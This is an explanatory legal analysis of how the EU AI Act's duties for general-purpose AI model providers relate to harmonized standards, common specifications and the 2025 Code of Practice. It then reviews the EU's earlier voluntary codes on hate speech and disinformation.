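# Standardizing EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models

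## Duties of model providers and the role of European standards

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and it sorts them by the risk of their use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four risk levels, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal or no risk. The detailed product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

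Chapter V of the AI Act covers the general-purpose models on which companies build applications. One large language model may end up in a recruitment tool, a customer-service chatbot and a programming assistant, so classifying models by use does not work well. The Act instead places duties directly on the companies that provide them. These duties are short and broadly worded, and the Act relies on European technical standards for the detail. No such standard exists yet for models, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills the gap for now.

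### General-purpose AI models and their providers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The full wording appears in *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that annotates the Act. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

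The AI Act's criterion of "significant generality" cannot be measured directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared two weeks before the duties began to apply, give a rule of thumb based on the computation used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still lack generality, and one below it may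 have enough. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The provider is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, including by download, through a cloud service or through a programming interface. The European Commission considers that even purely internal use can count if the model runs a process that is essential for a service to outsiders or that affects the rights of people in the Union.

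Many companies adapt another company's model. They become providers of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the adapting company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, which is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Most companies that build on a model are instead downstream providers, which provide an AI system containing someone else's model and depend on that model's provider for information about it.

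### Models with systemic risk

Providers of a small group of models, those with systemic risk, have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the Union market. That effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that contain it.

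Under Article 51, a model can enter this group in two ways. Usually it qualifies by having high-impact capabilities, which the Commission understands as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to designate a model below this threshold if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, for instance when better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation.

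The presumption is useful because a company can apply it early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's explanation that training such a model takes considerable planning, so a provider should know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. In the notification, it may argue that the model, despite its training, does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them by arguing a weak case.

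The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" made the models in the group, but that this might change. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. All four are now old. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, more models will cross it as developers spend more on training.

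### The duties

Article 53 sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds four for providers of models with systemic risk.

| Duty, in plain words | Provision | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation of the model and hand it to the authorities on request | Article 53(1)(a) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
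| Give downstream providers the information they need to use the model and meet their own duties | Article 53(1)(b) | All providers, with the same exception |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53(1)(c) | All providers |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Article 53(1)(d) | All providers |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
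| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level | Article 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Track, document and report serious incidents and possible fixes | Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats | Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk |

Providers must prepare one set of documentation for the authorities and another for downstream providers. The first covers the model's architecture, training and testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers need to hand it over only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. They must give the second to downstream providers without waiting for a request. It describes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output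 formats, and what a company needs to build the model into a product. Two annexes to the Act list the minimum content of each set.

For copyright, the provider must in particular identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The training summary must follow the AI Office's template. Article 53 requires only that the summary be "sufficiently detailed", and the template defines much of what that means.

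The open-source exception exempts providers only from the two documentation duties and from the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union. As the European Commission reads the exception, the license must allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetization, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

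Article 55 leaves far more open. As published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it names no protocol. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Providers must also assess risks that may stem from development, release and use, but the article sets no assessment method or acceptable level of risk. They must report incidents "without undue delay", with no set number of days, and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. CSET observed that it is unclear what the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks means in practice, which both companies trying to comply and officials checking compliance need to know.

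### Dates, enforcement and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives the original timetable. It exempted Article 101, which allows fines, from the 2025 date, so Article 101 fell under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

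During the year in between, providers owed the duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The AI Office used the time for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these talks as the Commission's first option, even now that it has stronger ones. If talks are not enough, the Commission can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

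The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaching the duties, giving misleading answers to a request for information and refusing to give access to the model. The provider has a right to a hearing before the Commission imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

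In July 2026 the EU changed much of the Act's timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late. It did not change these dates for model providers, although no one had begun to draft harmonized standards for them under the Act.

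### What a harmonized standard does

EU product law commonly states a required result, such as that a product must be safe, and technical experts then write down how to achieve it with current methods. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) illustrate this in *Standard Setting* with the example of lead in food. A legal text might require that the risk of lead poisoning be acceptable, which alone gives a food company little help. A standard can specify that the risk is acceptable for a given type of food if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a stated number of parts per million. The company then doesn't need a toxicologist to decide the question afresh, and an inspector can run the same test. If knowledge improves, the experts can revise the number without changing the law.

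A harmonized standard is a European standard that a European standards body has adopted at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It gains its full legal effect only after the Commission has confirmed that the text matches the law and cited the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, the gazette in which EU laws appear. Products that meet the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts a product's conformity must disprove it.

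Under the duty of adequate cybersecurity, for example, a model provider without a standard to follow has to persuade the AI Office that its protections are adequate, and it cannot be certain beforehand what will be enough. With a cited standard, the provider would show that it had followed the standard, and the AI Office would have to show why that was not enough. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a cybersecurity standard would not help with a provider's incident reports. Each standard cited under the AI Act will include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so that readers can see what it covers.

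Companies may ignore a harmonized standard and work from the legal text, with advice from lawyers or guides from industry groups, but they then don't receive a presumption of conformity. For now, providers that follow the Code of Practice don't receive one either. The European Parliament and Council stated in the Omnibus that the Act's codes of practice do not grant this presumption, although CSET had written in July 2025 that the Code did.

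The lead example also shows that the approach relies heavily on long experience with a product. Pouget and his co-authors think the experts now writing standards for high-risk AI systems are unlikely to find comparable numbers, because the field is too diverse and the products are too new. They expect standards that describe a process and leave much to expert judgment. General-purpose models are even newer and have more varied uses.

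### The bodies involved

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an unusually large role in regulating general-purpose models. It requests standards, decides whether to cite them, and has exclusive power to supervise the models' providers, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Its AI Office handles daily supervision, and in law a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, brings together the member states and has an advisory role. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice covers the duties of Articles 53 and 55.

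Three recognized European standards organizations, rather than the Commission, write the standards. They are independent of the EU institutions. CEN has a general remit, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications. National standards bodies send experts to the drafting groups and vote on the results. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for this work. Pouget and colleagues report that this has contributed to complaints that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process.

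CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and it drafts the standards for the AI Act. Commission officials sit in its meetings as observers and counsellors, without drafting. The Commission adopted its request to the two organizations in May 2023 and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025, a date that JTC 21 missed. The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
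- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management for providers
- conformity assessment

JTC 21 is writing these standards for high-risk AI systems, such as the CV-sorting tool, and the European Commission confirms that the standards now in development focus specifically on those systems. Some of the topics, such as risk management and cybersecurity, resemble the duties of model providers, but the standards address other articles of the Act. The Omnibus obliged the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but that obligation also concerns the requirements for high-risk systems and the product laws that overlap with them.

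## How the Act ties model duties to standards and codes

A provider of a general-purpose AI model can show that it meets its duties by complying with a harmonized standard, following a code of practice, or demonstrating what the AI Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 53(4) allows these options for the duties of all model providers, and Article 55(2) allows them for the extra duties of providers of models with systemic risk. The legal effect of each option depends on Article 40 on standards, Article 41 on common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Article 56 on codes of practice.

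The Omnibus changed only two of these five articles, adding a paragraph to Article 40(2) and replacing Article 56(6). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Older descriptions of Article 56 are therefore wrong on one point, the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", which commentators discussed at length.

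### Three routes and the burden of proof

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider that complies with a European harmonized standard receives a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers. The burden of proof passes to the Commission only after the provider proves that it did what the standard requires.

Until a harmonized standard is published, providers may also "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. The provider still has the burden of demonstrating compliance, but a signatory knows in advance that the European Commission expects evidence that it carried out the measures in the Code. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods offer. A provider can sign only some chapters, but the Commission warns that it then loses this benefit for the chapters it leaves out.

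A provider that uses neither a standard nor the Code must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". It has to argue that its method is good and then prove that it applied the method. The Act does not define "adequate". The provision is also badly drafted. It must mean providers that do neither, but its wording covers those who do not adhere to a code *or* do not comply with a standard. Read literally, it would apply to every signatory today, because there is no standard for models, and signing the Code would be pointless.

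### Standards under Article 40

Article 40 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, but its first paragraph also covers general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* gives the wording, under which authorities must presume that a system or model that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal meets its legal obligations. These are the requirements for high-risk systems or, for general-purpose models, the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Conforming to part of a standard creates a presumption only for the obligations which that part covers.

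This wording suits products better than companies. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the model, yet most of the duties concern what the provider does, and a model cannot conform to a standard on reporting incidents. Article 55(2) grants the presumption to the provider instead, so a standard that describes a company's procedures could still confer it.

The drafting of standards starts with a request from the Commission. Under Article 40(2), as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 40 AI Act*, the Commission "shall issue, without undue delay, standardisation requests" for all the requirements on high-risk systems "and, as applicable," for the duties of model providers. It is unclear whether "as applicable" leaves the Commission a choice.

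There is a good case that Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for general-purpose AI models as well as for high-risk systems. The verb "shall issue" governs the whole sentence. In Articles 40(1) and 41, "as applicable" only indicates which rules apply, the high-risk requirements for a system or the Chapter V duties for a model. If the phrase has the same function in Article 40(2), it does not make the request for model standards optional. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) also let providers rely on codes only "until" a standard appears, which suggests that the legislators expected one.

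In Article 40(2), however, "as applicable" follows "and", whereas in the other two places it follows "or" and selects between alternatives for a given product. A standardization request does not concern a given product, so there is nothing to select. Unless the phrase is superfluous, it means something close to "where appropriate". The word "all" also appears only before the high-risk requirements. When the legislators amended the paragraph in 2026, they added a firm duty to request further standards for high-risk systems but did not change the wording on models. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, likewise treats a request for models as optional for the Commission.

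The case for discretion seems slightly stronger. A firm duty would differ less in practice than it appears to, because "without undue delay" sets no date and the Commission could argue that a delay is justified while the technical knowledge is missing.

### Common specifications under Article 41

The Act also provides for the possibility that the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission may then adopt common specifications through an implementing act, a binding act by which it carries out a law under the control of a committee of member states. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions, and both must hold. The Commission must already have requested a standard, with one of these results:

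- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns
- the standards do not comply with the request

A further condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard for the requirements or duties in question, and the Commission does not expect one within a reasonable period.

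A provider whose model meets a common specification receives a presumption of conformity, as it would under a cited standard. A provider that uses its own solution instead must justify that the solution meets the duties to a level "at least equivalent" to the specification. This test is more exact than the adequacy Article 55(2) requires, because it compares the solution with a specific benchmark. If the Commission later cites a harmonized standard, it must repeal the parts of the specification that cover the same duties.

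The Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged. The Commission cannot yet use that article to write specifications for models, because it must first request standards from the standards bodies, and it has not done so for models.

### Adequacy, general validity and common rules under Article 56

Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under paragraph 6 of the original text, preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the AI Office and the AI Board together assessed whether a code covered these duties and published their view of its adequacy. The Commission could then approve the code by an implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union", but the Act did not explain what general validity meant.

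The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the paragraph. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, with the Board as adviser, and the amendment removed the power to approve a code and give it general validity. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published in November, had proposed this change. The reason given in Recital 41, part of the final text's explanatory preamble, is that codes have "limited legal effect", so the Commission does not strictly need an implementing act to approve them.

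Article 55(2) still refers to "an approved code of practice", although the Act no longer contains an approval procedure. Under Recital 41, providers are expected to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which suggests that "approved" should be read as "assessed as adequate". (The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently by mistake for Article 55(2).) The Commission and the Board had already confirmed the Code's adequacy under the old text, and its signatories can continue to rely on it.

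*The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out a broad and a narrow reading of what general validity would have meant for companies that refused to sign the Code. The broad reading draws on German labor law, where the state can declare a collective agreement binding on a whole sector, including employers that never agreed to it. General validity would have turned the Code into enforceable rules for every model provider, so a company could not have gained an advantage over its competitors by declining to sign. The narrow reading follows the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and limits general validity to making a code count throughout the Union. This is useful under the GDPR because many national authorities enforce that law. Only the Commission supervises model providers, so general validity would have had little effect under the narrow reading, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with the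 rest of the Act.

However, Article 55(2) lets providers that do not adhere to an *approved* code show compliance by other means. This option would be unnecessary if approval made a code binding on everyone. Recital 117 also leaves it open to providers that "choose not to rely on" codes or standards. General validity would therefore probably have confirmed the Code's status rather than compelled anyone to follow it. In any case, the Commission can no longer grant it. If a company refuses to sign, the Commission can enforce Articles 53 and 55 against it, but not the specific measures in the Code.

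Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also set binding detail for the model duties by adopting "common rules" through an implementing act, if a code could not be finalized by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would apply to all providers, whether or not they had signed a code. Unlike common specifications, they do not require a failed standardization request. Article 56 also attaches no presumption of conformity to them.

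Neither condition is met, because the Code was ready in time and passed its assessment. The Commission might still find the Code inadequate later, for instance if new models create risks it does not address. Whether the Commission could then adopt common rules is debatable. The wording of Article 56(9) suggests that it could, because the date applies only to finalizing a code and a separate "if" introduces the finding of inadequacy. Recital 117, however, ties both conditions to the time when the Act "becomes applicable", which has passed. The article should prevail, since recitals help to interpret a law but do not override it. The amended Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes, and a negative result would have little consequence if the Commission could no longer adopt common rules.

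### Whether the Code gives a presumption of conformity

Many commentators have written that adhering to the Code gives signatories a presumption of conformity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says they can use this presumption once the AI Office has found the Code adequate, and CSET took the same view. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's note, makes the weaker claim that the Commission's questions and answers on the Code treat signing as "strong proof of compliance". In those questions and answers, the European Commission more modestly describes the Code as outlining "a way" to demonstrate compliance.

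Under the Act, complying with a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity, but adhering to a code of practice does not. Article 55(2) allows providers to "rely on" codes in one sentence and grants the presumption for standards in the next. Recital 117 makes the same distinction. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a July 2025 post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, noted that adherence brings no presumption. In its answers on standards, the European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". This is correct about codes but slightly too strong, because a common specification would also carry one. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, the Code states that adherence does not necessarily constitute evidence of compliance. Recital 41 of the Omnibus has since confirmed that codes carry no presumption.

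Signing the Code is easily mistaken for gaining a presumption of conformity because it has similar practical advantages. The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement for providers that adhere to the Code on monitoring that adherence. It must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that keeps to the Code may therefore see no practical difference as long as the Commission is satisfied with the Code.

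The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose a signatory tests a model according to the Code, and the model is later found to have a dangerous capability that the tests missed. The Commission could conclude that the testing fell short of Article 55(1)(a), and the provider would then have to defend its tests on their merits. Adherence to the Code would count in the provider's favor but would not decide the matter. If the provider had followed a cited standard instead, the Commission would need evidence that the tests were insufficient.

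### When a standard displaces the Code

Providers may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". "Published" could mean either that CEN and CENELEC have released the standard or that the European Commission has later listed a reference to it in the Official Journal. In its answers on standards, the Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first AI standards in 2026, and planned to review then whether it could publish references to them. Bassani and Sanchez, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, use the word in the second sense, writing of standards "published in the Official Journal". The Commission may decline to cite a standard that does not match the law.

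"Published" is better read as meaning cited in the Official Journal than published by CEN and CENELEC. If publication by CEN and CENELEC counted, providers could lose the ability to rely on the Code before the standard gave them a presumption of conformity. They would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance while the Commission reviewed the text, and indefinitely if it refused to cite it. Citation also fits the wording of Article 41(4), in which a standards body has "adopted" a standard and only the reference in the Official Journal is "published". Recital 117 supports the other reading, since it describes a standard as "published and assessed as suitable", and the Commission's assessment comes before citation. But that sentence of the recital concerns when the presumption starts, not when reliance on codes ends.

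It is also unclear how much of the Code a harmonized standard would displace. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to "a" harmonized standard, so a standard on one duty might seem to end reliance on the Code for all of them. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that standards could supersede the entire effort behind the Code. Article 41(4) lends this reading some support because it provides for the partial repeal of common specifications, which shows that the legislators knew how to write a partial rule and did not write one for codes.

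The rule in Article 55(2) that a harmonized standard ends reliance on a code cannot be applied quite literally, because the standards that JTC 21 is drafting for high-risk systems are also harmonized standards. It would be absurd if a standard on, say, the quality of datasets for recruitment software ended reliance on a code for language models. The rule must therefore mean a standard that covers the duties in question, and it is then reasonable to conclude that a standard displaces the Code only for the duties it covers. The next sentence of Article 55(2) limits the presumption in the same way, "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is also to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would make little sense if any new standard made a code useless.

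### Example: a standard for model evaluation alone

Suppose CEN and CENELEC produce a standard on model evaluation, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It covers Article 55(1)(a) and no other duty. Three companies provide models with systemic risk. One has signed the Code and continues to follow it in full. Another has signed nothing and uses its own methods throughout. The last has not signed either, but adopts the new standard for its evaluations. If a standard displaces the Code only for the duty it covers, they must prove the following:

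| Duty | Signatory following the Code | Non-signatory using its own methods | Non-signatory following the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Its evaluations under the Code are adequate alternative means | Its own evaluations are adequate | It met the standard; the Commission must then disprove conformity |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | It carried out the Code's measures | Its own methods are adequate | Its own methods are adequate |
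| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | It carried out the Code's measures | Its own methods are adequate | Its own methods are adequate |

The signatory's position on evaluation weakens immediately, even though it runs the same tests as before. It can submit the same records, but it can no longer rely on the permission in Article 55(2) and must argue that its methods are adequate in their own right. It does not have to show that they match the standard, because the "at least equivalent" test applies only to common specifications, but the AI Office would probably compare the two anyway. The signatory could avoid the argument by adopting the standard for its evaluations and keeping the Code for everything else, which would give it the best position available on every duty. The AI Office could also encourage revising the Code to align its evaluation measures with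 the standard.

For the non-signatory that uses its own methods, the citation changes nothing in law. It had to demonstrate adequate means before and still does.

The company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only with the duties the standard covers. Article 55(1)(a) expressly includes adversarial testing, so if the standard described how to measure a model's capabilities but left out adversarial testing, the company would have to prove separately that it had met that part of the duty. The presumption would not cover risk assessment and mitigation either. If a properly conducted evaluation found that the model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, the company would have met its duty to evaluate, but it would still have to prove that it had assessed the resulting risk and done enough to reduce it.

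The table would change considerably if any relevant standard ended reliance on the Code altogether. On the day a standard on evaluation was cited, the signatory would also lose the Code for risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, with no standard to replace it. For all the duties in Article 55, it would be in the same position as a company that had never signed. It might still be able to rely on the Code for its Article 53 duties, because Article 53(4) permits this separately. The standard would therefore make compliance harder to prove in three areas it does not address. It is hard to believe the legislators intended this, but only the Court of Justice could rule it out authoritatively.

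## EU codes of practice before the AI Act

The EU began using voluntary codes to regulate technology companies in 2016, eight years before it adopted the AI Act. Online platforms agreed to codes on hate speech and disinformation that at first had almost no legal backing. Data protection law, by contrast, created codes with accredited monitors. Outside reviewers have assessed how well the platforms kept their promises, which provides some evidence of what a code can achieve.

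### Self-regulation and co-regulation

In self-regulation, companies set and follow their own rules without being legally required to. In co-regulation, a public authority helps make the rules, and a law usually gives them some effect. *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025), by the think tank Interface, defines co-regulation as a process in which the regulator and the companies subject to the rules negotiate them together, often with consumer groups and other outsiders. The boundary is blurred in practice. For instance, the Commission convened the forum that wrote the first disinformation code but called the code self-regulatory.

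EU policymakers long considered codes too weak to replace legislation, though the United Kingdom used them widely. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, attitudes began to change when the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices backed codes with a legal sanction. Under the directive, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. Codes also let the EU act on digital issues on which it was not ready to legislate.

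### The hate speech code of 2016

In May 2016 the Commission agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists eight later signatories, including Instagram in 2018, TikTok in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2021. The speech it covered was already illegal, because a 2008 EU decision required member states to criminalize certain forms of racism and xenophobia. The code dealt with how companies should respond to reports of it.

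Companies promised to prohibit hate speech in their rules, review most reports within 24 hours and remove content where necessary. They also agreed to train their reviewers, name contacts for national authorities and work with "trusted flaggers", organizations whose reports reach the company through a dedicated channel.

The Commission measured compliance through monitoring rounds instead of relying on the companies' own figures. In each round, civil society organizations and a few public bodies spent about six weeks reporting content they considered illegal, then recorded how quickly the company reviewed it and whether it was removed. In the first round, 12 organizations in nine countries sent 600 reports (European Commission, 2016). In the seventh, 36 organizations sent 3,634 reports from 21 countries.

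The 2016 and 2019 results below come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), and the later ones come from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021 and 2022).

| Year of results | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
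| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The early improvement is large, but the code may not have caused all of it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which applied fully from January 2018, exposed large platforms to fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with illegal content. The mix of countries and organizations also changed between rounds, and the Commission does not treat the figures as statistically representative. YouTube's removal rate rose from 58.8% in 2021 to 90.4% in 2022, which suggests either its conduct or the sample changed a great deal in one year.

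The average share of reports that companies reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points after 2020. No company missed the code's target, because it required them to review only "the majority" of reports in that time, which means anything above half. Even Twitter, the slowest in 2022, reviewed 54.3%.

Removal rates are harder to interpret, because a company should not remove lawful speech that someone has reported by mistake. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the reporting organization in 15.5% of cases. The Commission had earlier called a removal rate of about 70% satisfactory, because it can be difficult to distinguish illegal hatred from protected expression. The average removal rate in the tests may also overstate what an ordinary user could expect, because it includes reports made through trusted channels. In 2022 the removal rate for those reports was 25.4 percentage points higher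 than for reports made through the channels open to everyone.

### The disinformation code of 2018

Most disinformation is legal, so a code on it could not simply speed up the enforcement of existing law. The Commission defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The platforms and advertising associations drafted the code, with advice from a separate board of academics, media representatives and civil society groups. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations signed it in October 2018. Microsoft and TikTok signed later.

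The code contained 15 commitments on advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and access for researchers. Each signatory chose the commitments it considered relevant to its services and reported on its own progress once a year. The signatories also promised to select an outside organization to review those reports but never managed to engage one. The only sanction was expulsion, which would have required companies to act against one of their peers.

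The European Commission reviewed the code's first-year results in its *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) and found the clearest benefit in political advertising. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms labeled political advertisements and opened searchable public libraries of them, for the first time in the EU. In *Cracking the Code*, an evaluation for the research organization ISD, Colliver (2020) also found the most notable progress in political advertising.

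The Commission criticized the code for its uneven application, missing definitions, gaps in coverage and the weaknesses of self-regulation. For example, the platforms had agreed to develop a definition of "issue-based advertising", meaning advertisements on social questions such as health or the economy. Only Facebook did so, and platforms continued to disclose such advertisements in different ways. Researchers still received data at the platforms' discretion.

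Many of the numbers in the reports did not help the Commission assess the platforms' policies. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but the platforms reported this kind of activity for the whole world, so the Commission could not work out what the policies had achieved in the EU, let alone in a single member state. It therefore called for two sets of indicators. Service-level indicators would measure the results of a policy on one platform, such as how many users engaged with known disinformation sites. Structural indicators would measure how common disinformation was overall, and so whether the code had made any difference.

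Companies that had not signed avoided the costs of compliance and could attract users whom signatories had removed. TikTok joined only in June 2020, after becoming a channel for COVID-19 conspiracy theories earlier that year. Among advertisers, no individual brand had joined.

### The strengthened code of 2022

The Commission published guidance in May 2021 on how to fix these faults, and 34 signatories presented a new code in June 2022. By the Commission's count, it contains 44 commitments and 128 measures. Companies still chose which commitments to sign. Large platforms had to report every six months, with figures for individual member states, and a permanent task force chaired by the Commission could revise the commitments.

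Signatories could also leave. Twitter, now X, withdrew completely in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought it. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned that its compliance with EU law would be scrutinized vigorously and urgently. Interface reported in November 2025 that no consequences had yet followed.

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) assessed the remaining large signatories, Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers for each service compared the companies' reports for the first half of 2024 with outside sources and rated each company on eight commitments. Of the 32 ratings, four were "high", 16 "partial" and 12 "low". Microsoft received "low" on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer caution that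 its services carry different risks.

These ratings mostly measure how complete and verifiable the reports were. Google, for example, described well-designed features that give users background on a website, but supplied too little data to show whether they worked. Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts on how useful the companies' efforts were, and the results sometimes differed from the ratings. The experts rated Meta's support for research "excellent", while the reviewers rated its reporting on the three research commitments only "partial" or "low". The quality of a company's reporting evidently can differ from the quality of its conduct, so a monitor who sees only reports may judge the company too harshly or too leniently.

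### Codes under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gave both platform codes a legal basis. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or public debate.

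Under Article 45, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 45 Codes of conduct*, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, encourage companies to draw up voluntary codes. If a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to take part. The Commission and the Board must aim to ensure that each code has clear objectives, performance indicators and regular reporting, and must publish their conclusions on whether it meets its aims. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 only lets the Commission and the Board "invite" them to take the necessary action.

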